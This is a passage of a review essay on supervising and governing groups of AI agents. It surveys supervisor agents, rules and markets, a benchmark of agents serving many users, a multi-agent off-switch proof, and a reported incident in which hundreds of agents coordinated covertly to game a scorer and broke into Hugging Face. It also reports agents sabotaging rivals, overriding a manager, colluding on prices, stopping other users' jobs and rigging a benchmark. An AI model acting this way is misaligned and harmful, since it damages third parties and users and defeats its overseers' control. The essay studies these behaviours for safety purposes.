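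They recommend trying a supervisor on about 50 tasks before deploying it. This is sensible, but if only 11 percent of runs succeed, the pilot would include about five successes, which is very few for estimating how often the supervisor would turn a success into a failure.

These results conflict with the steering agent's less than they seem to, because Vasudev and colleagues trained their model to predict failure, while the steering agent learned from what happened after it intervened. A supervisor that can predict failure can't necessarily prevent it. *MAS-Gate* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for training on outcomes, with tests that went beyond search. Its supervisor, the Editor, may intervene only once per run, for example by having an agent redo its work or by adding a checking step. The Editor learned from the difference in results between finished runs with and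 without its change, minus a penalty for more disruptive changes. Across six sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and household chores, groups with the trained 8-billion-parameter Editor averaged 47.9, compared with about 34 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.4-Mini did the same job without being trained for it. But the comparison includes no group without a supervisor, so part of the gap may be harm done by the untrained models.

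Limiting false alarms also protects good runs. If a supervisor checks a good run 20 times and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 64 percent of good runs will have at least one. *Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses this with a statistical method called testing by betting. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at every step that something is wrong, at odds that would be fair if the run were fine. Provided those odds are set correctly, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 in a good run, however long the run lasts, so a supervisor that waits for the stake to reach 20 will interrupt at most 5 percent of good runs. If d fell to 5 percent and r stayed at 12, intervening would help whenever more than 29 percent of runs failed, but in practice a supervisor that waits longer would also rescue fewer runs.

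How a supervisor intervenes also matters. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a supervisor that picks the least disruptive response available. Once the agent has completed the expected corrections, the supervisor intervenes only to break a loop of repeated calls.

### Giving the work to a different agent

A supervisor can also change which agent does the work. Hosseini and colleagues' controller, REDEREF, uses Thompson sampling to choose. It draws a random number for each agent and gives the task to the agent with the highest number. Each agent's number comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β), and α and β both start at 1. A judge, usually another language model, then rules on the result. A success adds 1 to the agent's α and a failure adds 1 to its β, so an agent with eight successes and two failures has a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. After a failure, the controller revises the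 request using the judge's criticism and draws again.

With 16 agents and tasks that each needed several of them, REDEREF succeeded 96.65 percent of the time. An otherwise identical system that chose agents at random succeeded 96.46 percent of the time, though REDEREF used 28 percent fewer tokens. When the researchers made the biology agent produce bad work for the second half of 100 tasks, the agent's contributions fell from 12 to none, but the average quality of the final answers fell only from 84.5 to 81.8 out of 100.

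REDEREF was slow to learn which agents were good at which tasks. In a series of 55 electrical-engineering tasks, it took an average of 8.1 rounds to choose the electrical-engineering agent in the first half and 6.9 in the second. This may be partly because each agent has one rating for all kinds of work, although REDEREF can adjust its starting values using similar past tasks. Qiao (2026) argues in *CADMAS-CTX* that a single trust score for each agent no longer works in modern systems.

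REDEREF also depends heavily on its judge. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the judge's mistakes multiply the cost of learning which agents are good by

1 / (1 − a − b)

where a is how often the judge approves bad work and b is how often it rejects good work. If a is 10 percent and b is 20 percent, learning costs 1.43 times as much. If they add up to 100 percent, the verdicts contain no information. The proof assumes that the judge makes mistakes about every agent at the same rates. That may well be false if the judge shares a model with some of the agents and tends to approve the errors it would have made itself.

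### People as supervisors

A human supervisor doesn't share a model with the agents, but people get tired. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair faulty plans for groups of agents and find the right answers. Participants could edit a diagram of the plan, run one step at a time and read each result. In one of two sessions, they also had tools for rewriting a selected part of the plan and for merging or splitting steps automatically. These tools reduced effort, but the plans were slightly better without them.

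Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted results that merely looked plausible. The study took each person 70 to 171 minutes, much less than a working day of supervising agents.

The researchers also tested this kind of correction on mathematics problems. Plans gave the right answer 84 percent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan in response to a comment, and 55 percent when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. In the second case, the new part often didn't fit the rest of the plan.

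*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) observes that when someone supervises many agents, their attention goes to interventions that should not have been necessary. It proposes judging a repair by how much it reduces the supervisor's work, including watching as well as intervening. An agent that rarely needs correction can still take a lot of work to supervise if someone has to watch it all day to find out when it does.

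### What a supervisor cannot see

The steering agent and the Editor both learned from tasks with known answers. A company that wants a market report or a new product design usually has no reference answer to score a million continuations against. It could use another model to score them, but the supervisor would then learn to produce whatever that model scores highly, including work it overrates by mistake.

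A supervisor may also lack the information it needs. In the bus report, a supervisor that read only the handoffs would see the researcher's figure of 31 percent and have no reason to object. A different model would not help unless it opened the city's web page. Such checks take time, and the agents keep working in the meantime. In *RIDAR*, the supervising agent hands slow evidence-gathering to subagents and makes the final judgment itself. Even this supervisor needs a check at the end because some violations become clear only after the last step, so the system keeps the session open until the review is complete and sends the work back if necessary.

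Coordination is probably a bigger obstacle than speed to supervising thousands of agents. At 0.3 seconds each, quick estimates for all 2.7 million messages on the Navier–Stokes problem would take one steering agent about 225 hours. If one message in ten triggered 30 seconds of reasoning, that would add 2,250 hours. About 28 steering agents could do all this in the 88 hours that the disproof took, if the messages were as quick to read as those in the tests, and 28 is a small addition to 10,000 workers. But each steering agent would see only a fraction of the work, and a correction that makes sense for that part may not fit the rest. To avoid this, the steering agents would have to tell one another what they had seen and agree on what to change, which would make them a multi-agent system too.

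## The case for changing the rules and the setting

People who run large organisations cannot watch everyone, so they rely heavily on rules. A company that requires two signatures on every large payment needs to know much less about how honest each signer is. Some researchers want to govern groups of agents the same way, by changing the permissions, procedures and penalties that the agents work under.

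In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make the case with a story about a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales ahead, and ninety boats turn back, some because their captains pity the whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, so more captains may ignore the next warning. Training better agents, like finding kinder captains, helps, but it leaves the well-behaved at a disadvantage wherever nobody enforces the rules. Bariach and Law borrow from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape constant strife by giving up some freedoms to a common power rather than by becoming better people.

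Anthropic's researchers reach a similar view from trials in which agents believed liars and ignored colleagues who were right. Human courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Courts and reputations change what people gain by being honest and correct some mistakes about whom to trust, but they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth. Agents, by contrast, start with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

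Agents can invent rules. For Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), researchers put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach. They spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food with a ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators. An agent called Ada became the leader because it came first in the directory, which is a poor way to choose one. The run had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the rules did any good.

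### How a rule acts on an agent

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed list of possible rules. They worry that a network of limited agents with complementary skills could become generally intelligent as a whole, perhaps without anyone noticing. They propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet by monitored gateways. In their view, a group may even be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because regulators can see the dealings between agents but not a model's reasoning.

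Some of the rules limit an agent's access. An agent would register a role, such as "data analyst", and the market's software would let it use only the tools and databases that the role requires. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn, for example, against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions on a web page and send the attacker the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Hyland and colleagues would limit orchestrators too, since an orchestrator with access to everything would be the all-powerful single agent that the design was meant to avoid.

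Other rules determine who decides, whether by vote, by auction or by appointing a lead. For paid work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest contracts written in code that withhold payment until an AI judge has checked the result against the terms. Agents would have a reason to manipulate the judge, so it would have to come from an independent body.

Rules can also govern timing. A rule might require an agent to read its messages before it commits the group to something, or end its claim on a task if it has done nothing for an hour. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that slow down particular agents or pause the whole market when activity jumps.

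Another proposal is to charge agents for the trouble they cause others. In a shared database, for example, an agent that adds text 95 percent redundant with what is already there makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee. A small charge per request could also have helped with the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents would have paid about $20 for each job that got through.

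The last kind of rule puts a price on breaking a promise. Tomašev and colleagues would have an agent deposit a stake before it takes on important work, and forfeit the stake if an AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose cheating would gain the agent g, the stake is S, and the overseer condemns cheats with probability q and honest agents with probability e. Cheating then doesn't pay if

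(q − e) × S > g

If cheating would gain an agent $100, and the overseer catches 30 percent of cheats but also condemns 5 percent of honest agents, the stake must exceed $400 to deter cheating. If the overseer caught 80 percent of cheats and still condemned 5 percent of honest agents, a stake of about $133 would be enough. A less accurate overseer therefore requires a larger stake, which small owners may be unable to afford even if they are honest.

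Reputation works without a deposit, because an agent caught cheating loses its future business. If an honest agent earns v on each deal and there is always a probability δ of another deal, exclusion costs it

v × δ / (1 − δ)

With v at $10 and δ at 0.9, exclusion costs $90, slightly less than the $100 that cheating would gain. But if the owner can register a new agent for $5, that cost falls to $5. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore tie every agent's identity to the verified legal identity of its owner, including agents that other agents create. Because an agent can be copied or repurposed at will, a penalty has to fall on a person or company.

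### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures do not exist yet. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing simple rules among agents with different users. It introduces a benchmark called MAMUBench. The team ran 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each, and 74 of them make up the benchmark. In each scenario, several simulated users want different things from the same limited resource.

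In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million, so the agents have to decide which jobs matter most. In the second setting, four programmers each want a fix merged into shared software before a release, and there isn't time to test every fix. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and fitting one in means rebooking a routine patient. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group food order, restaurant booking or trip, and one user makes a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

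The researchers compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table shows results for the two Claude models when the team's agents could exchange messages. The figures for the computing budget and the release are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who were booked in time and for whom the patient they displaced got a new appointment.

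| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal-assistant tests, a single agent honoured the user's request about twice as often as a team did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra also did worse in teams in these tests. In the clinic tests, which covered all five models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, the gap between single agents and teams depended on whether the facts about a patient arrived over several calls or in one. With several calls, GPT-5.6-sol scored 93 percent as a single agent and 57 percent as a team. With one call, it scored 97 percent as a single agent and 93 percent as a team.

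Without messages, teams barely functioned on the computing-budget task, where Opus 5 scored 7 percent and Sonnet 5 scored 2 percent. In the clinic task, though, four of the five models did at least as well without messages as with them, and Opus 5 did 11.5 points better. The clinic's agents also shared patient notes and a calendar, which probably gave them most of the information they needed.

The agents failed differently in each setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario,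 so judging a group by its total output can miss harm to individual users.

In the clinic, the agents often had the information but didn't act on it. The booking agent had all the facts in 57 percent of the cases where Opus 5 failed a patient whose facts had come in over several calls. It usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 tended to offer a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department.

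The personal assistants' problem was timing. In 94 to 99 percent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the request in its context in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, because it acted before the message arrived.

### Each failure needed its own rule

In the computing-budget task, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead, including one that could only give advice, improved results at every team size. With a lead told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. In the software-release task, teams reached 97 percent when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead announced at the start which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without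 a lead.

In the clinic, three instructions were enough to raise success from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. The instructions were to book urgent patients that day without offering an alternative, to act on what the agents heard about a patient even from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call.

A lead was almost useless to the personal assistants. The researchers reran failed runs and counted how many then honoured the request:

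| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only the lead can place the order | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same, plus notes on each item and its owner's approval | 78.9 | 72.0 |

The first row is the control that many debugging experiments lack, and it shows how much of the recovery was due to chance. Blocking early orders still added about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The lead failed here because the group already had someone to place the order, and a lead that hasn't read its messages will leave out the same request. Written rules against ordering early and overriding other users also helped, but the teams still scored well below the single agent. An agent can't consider a message that hasn't reached it, so the software had to make it wait.

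These gains may be smaller in other scenarios, because the researchers tested their remedies on the same scenarios they had used to find the problems. They also appear to have compared the instructed teams with single agents that lacked the new instructions, which might have helped single agents too. Language models judged whether an agent had consented to losing a job, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones. More testing is expensive, since running teams of Opus 5 agents through the benchmark's 74 scenarios once uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

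The results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern agents by rules, because simple rules made a large difference without any retraining. They also suggest that the approach depends on debugging more than its advocates might like. Someone had to find out that one team lacked a decision and another lacked a pause for reading, because a designer who had seen only the computing budget would have given every group a lead.

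### Better coordination without better results

Several of these remedies were sentences in a prompt. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, examined how far such sentences can change how a group works together. Ten agents played a game in which each proposed a whole number and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't talk, see one another's numbers or learn the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents always guess alike, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 243. They also tend to overshoot and then correct together. To win reliably, they have to respond differently from one another.

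Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts, using GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To measure coordination, he divided the information that two agents' guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts:

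total = only in A's guess + only in B's + in either + only in both together

Two coin tosses illustrate the last part, called synergy. Seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two match, but seeing both gives the answer. The third part, redundancy, is what the two guesses have in common, and Riedl interprets it as a sign that the agents are aligned on the same goal.

The personas made the agents consistently different from one another. One agent, for example, justified its guess by citing its experience herding cattle. With the added instruction, the agents differed more, and their guesses also became useful for predicting how far off the group would be in the next round. By these measures, the ten agents had become more like a team.

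Yet the three prompts produced no significant difference in how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with both did better. The estimated benefit of the third prompt through increased synergy just missed statistical significance. One game can't settle how prompts affect teamwork in general, but the result is a reason not to judge a rule by whether the agents look more organised. Assigning roles or a chief executive also made little difference in Anthropic's game-building trial.

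### Sellers that matched prices without talking

Some behaviour persists after a rule change designed to stop it. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. Economists expect identical sellers who compete only on price to undercut one another until the price is barely above 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding instead. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices.

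Cutting off direct communication between agents, the obvious remedy, may not prevent collusion. When the researchers removed every means of direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but its account doesn't give the price levels, which matter because competing sellers also end up with matching prices, at a lower level. Anthropic's reading is still plausible, since Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier economic research in which much simpler pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

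A standard economic model shows why a public board might be enough. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of π per round at a high price. A seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of π once, after which everyone competes and nobody makes a profit. If the probability of another round is δ, keeping the price high is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) to each seller, so undercutting doesn't pay as long as

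δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers can keep prices high only if the probability of another round is at least 67 percent, and eight sellers need at least 87.5 percent. For agents that trade all day, the probability will usually be higher than either figure. The agents don't need to communicate, provided that each can see when another cuts its price.

Reputation works when agents expect to deal with each other again and can see what others do. These conditions encourage an agent to keep its promises to customers, but they also help sellers hold one another to a high price. A designer who publishes every transaction to deter fraud may therefore make price-fixing easier. Hiding the listings from sellers would make undercutting harder to detect, but a seller's agent could pose as a buyer to see them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing and keeping the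 exact criteria secret, since agents that knew a threshold would stay just below it.

### Who would enforce the rules

A company can impose any of these rules on its own agents. When agents have different owners, the most natural enforcer is whoever controls the resource they share, such as the clinic for its calendar or the delivery service for the shopping cart. Either could make its software refuse a booking or an order until the agent has read its messages, regardless of which model the agent runs on or what its owner wants.

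Enforcement works only if the enforcer wants the right outcome. A marketplace that takes a commission on sales may have little reason to break up a price agreement. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. They hope that a safety certificate would let careful agents charge more, and that insurers would refuse to cover agents without proper controls. Both would require someone who can judge how risky an agent is.

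Some harms fall outside any single platform's control. For example, two agents might make a deal on one site that hurts somebody on another. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes that cross platforms. He would divide governing powers among different institutions, as financial markets do, and judge any arrangement by whether an injured person can reach someone with the authority to put things right.

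Tomašev and colleagues take company law as a model because it holds a firm liable as a whole, without dividing blame among its employees. This suits a group of agents deployed by one firm. If a hundred agents have a hundred different owners, however, there is no single firm to hold liable, and a court would first need to work out which agents contributed to the harm. The proposed market would help by keeping tamper-proof records and a central directory of owners. But whoever runs the directory could decide who gets to trade, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of it.

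Their plan also assumes that someone builds such a market and that agents have to use it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes markets that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and sealed markets from those open to the ordinary economy. An open market that nobody designed has no entry point where an agent's identity can be checked or its stake collected.

Governments and companies have agreed on little of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes practices for multi-agent systems as still under research, while some of the other principles are easier to put into effect. It also divides responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud companies and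 open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents safe alone.

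## Does making each agent safe make the group safe?

Even where nobody can enforce rules, the company that trained a model influences every agent that runs on it, whoever owns the agent. Developers could therefore try to make groups safe by training each agent to be honest, considerate and willing to stop. If that worked, groups would need far less supervision and far fewer rules.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

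The most encouraging evidence comes from the trial in which Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. None knew about the others at the start. The researchers had seen a similar conflict among agents in real use. They ran the trial 120 times with each model, and each run lasted four hours.

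With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and programs. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. But 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of these truces, the agents realised that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

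Every model had the same set-up, so the differences in outcome came from the models themselves. That is encouraging for efforts to make groups safe through training. But in some Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce only after one had won by force and then given back control. On a live system, a few minutes of sabotage could do lasting damage.

Agents can also reach a truce by making a decision that belongs to their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other agents gave up on what their own users had asked for.

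Anthropic's researchers suspect that reaching a truce depends on whether a model considers how the others see the situation and whether it stops to ask when its instructions are ambiguous. Developers can presumably train models to do both. The researchers don't attribute the truces to greater capability, since their most capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents to work together. Anthropic's researchers predict that groups of agents that specialise and coordinate will outperform groups whose members search separately. OpenAI already trains some models to delegate work to other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects developers to do more of this training, with more complex groups, as they prepare agents for larger tasks.

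A developer might not need to train every agent. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues trained a single "seed" agent to cooperate and let it interact with untrained ones, both in a simple game with group discussion and in a simulated world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. They report that cooperation spread from the seed to the others. If so, bad behaviour can probably spread the same way.

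### Corrigible agents that will not wait

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. This matters for safety because people can then repair an agent whose goals turn out to be wrong. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each agent is.

They start from a model of a single agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent can act immediately, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has some value u, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The agent is unsure of u. The human knows it but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

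e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a higher β means a more error-prone human. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time.

Waiting allows the human to block a harmful action, at the risk of losing a good one. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent does best to wait exactly when

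|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent therefore defers when it is unsure enough of its own judgment and confident enough in the human's. If σ and β are both 1, it defers when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose a marketing manager oversees two agents, each of which can launch one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. σ and β are again 1. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

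The table shows what the agents expect from each combination of choices. Agent 1's estimate comes first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own estimate from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both have launched, neither would gain by waiting instead. Both agents have overridden the manager, and by their own estimates both are worse off than if both had waited.

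The reason is that an agent that waits gives the manager the option of running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. If agent 2 has already launched, agent 1's campaign changes the outcome by

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1's estimate of z has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is now 0.32/2, or 0.16, so the agent launches without asking.

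If the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, z would equal u₁ and the other agent's choice would make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group. But small departures from addition can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.40 would value adding it to the other at 0.55 and would stop waiting. The researchers found the same failure with several other ways of combining values and consider it the norm.

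In the model, agents choose at the same moment, know each other's beliefs and cannot talk. Real agents usually can talk, and might agree to wait. The failure also requires a manager who makes mistakes. Waiting only adds to the manager's options, so if the manager always picked the best one, an agent could never do better by launching. In the example, the manager would approve a campaign worth 0.48 only 62 percent of the time, not much better than chance. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that corrigibility carries over to groups, but it doesn't show how often real agents would refuse to wait.

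In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used an example in which trust matters more. Two countries' agents detect a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both agents wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. An agent does better by waiting if it thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the other will act. Training both agents to wait could keep the peace, but only if each has good reason to believe that the other was trained this way too.

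### Organisations that leave out the ethics

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared groups of agents with single agents running on the same model. They set 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful. Ten were consulting projects based on cases brought by US federal agencies. For example, one client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, and a real lender had raised its own through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

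The consulting groups had managers, specialists and interns that emailed one another. The software groups had a project manager and several programmers. The researchers scored each result for business value and ethics. For the consulting projects, ethics meant following principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, it meant recommending few false articles and missing few cases of sepsis.

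Groups of Opus 4.1 agents got better business results than a single Opus 4.1 agent but behaved less ethically. People rated the ethics of 74 of the consulting proposals from 0 to 1, without knowing the source of each, and gave the groups an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but 78 percent of the gap in the AI grader's scores remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

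They traced the problem partly to the way groups divide work. A single agent sees the whole problem, but in a group, an agent that makes financial projections sees only the financial question, and any limit that the manager didn't write into its instructions tends to be lost. The ethics were left out in much the same way as the core module in the coding run, which the orchestrator assigned to nobody.

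Agents that objected had little effect. The others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that were willing to help. In the software groups, agents reviewed one another's work but mostly ran the existing tests and approved it. One programmer agent wrote a balanced method for ranking news articles, then approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible and didn't point out the conflict.

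A newer model helped a good deal. The table shows how far groups scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a better model can close the ethics gap between single agents and groups, but not reliably. Their results are more encouraging when judged by the groups' own scores. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and groups by 0.213, leaving the gap unchanged. In all three settings, groups running on Opus 4.5 scored at least as well on ethics as a single agent running on Opus 4.1. A company that has to use a group anyway may care more about this improvement than about the remaining gap. However, with Opus 4.5 the groups also lost most of their business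 advantage on the consulting and sepsis tasks.

The researchers also found a similarly large gap for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, but little or none for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. All of these models are now old. Changing the size or structure of the consulting groups made little difference, and adding a review did not close the gap.

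Hammond, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, had given a broader warning with other colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Anderson quotes their concern that groups might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The consulting groups fit this description fairly well, but they were small and the harm was hypothetical. A much larger group caused actual harm in July 2026.

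### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own virtual computer, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they all used the same store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there.

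Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its servers and obtained some private data.

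The board began with a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the expected answers. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they set out to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. The scorer did not check their methods, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

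One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and many agents specialised. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, reasoned that its task was impossible, and concluded, "peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to harm a real company's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined.

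Some agents refused, including a few that left after reading what the others were doing and one that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it. As in the consulting groups, agents that objected could stay out of the harmful work but seldom stopped it.

Most agents seem to have joined for their own purposes, and the group influenced them mainly by showing them what was possible and sharing the means to do it. The investigators had a model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These figures are rough, because the investigators had no time to check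 them closely and the model that did the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

The incident is also a poor guide to how products would behave. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that make its models refuse dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later tested an agent with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

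OpenAI normally uses monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages as early as May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the package store in July did not know how significant that was. When they rebuilt the store, they erased an earlier message board without realising what it was, and the agents made a new one within days. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

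Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. So the members were not safe to begin with, and it is fair to argue that well-trained agents would never have started such a board. But the training would have to be extremely reliable. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board like this, and agents behaved independently, a launch of 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that would.

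Anthropic's models have coordinated without permission too. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Mythos 5 is also the model whose agents almost always reached a truce. An agent that is good at reaching agreements with other agents may also make ones that its operator would have forbidden.

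### How misbehaviour spreads

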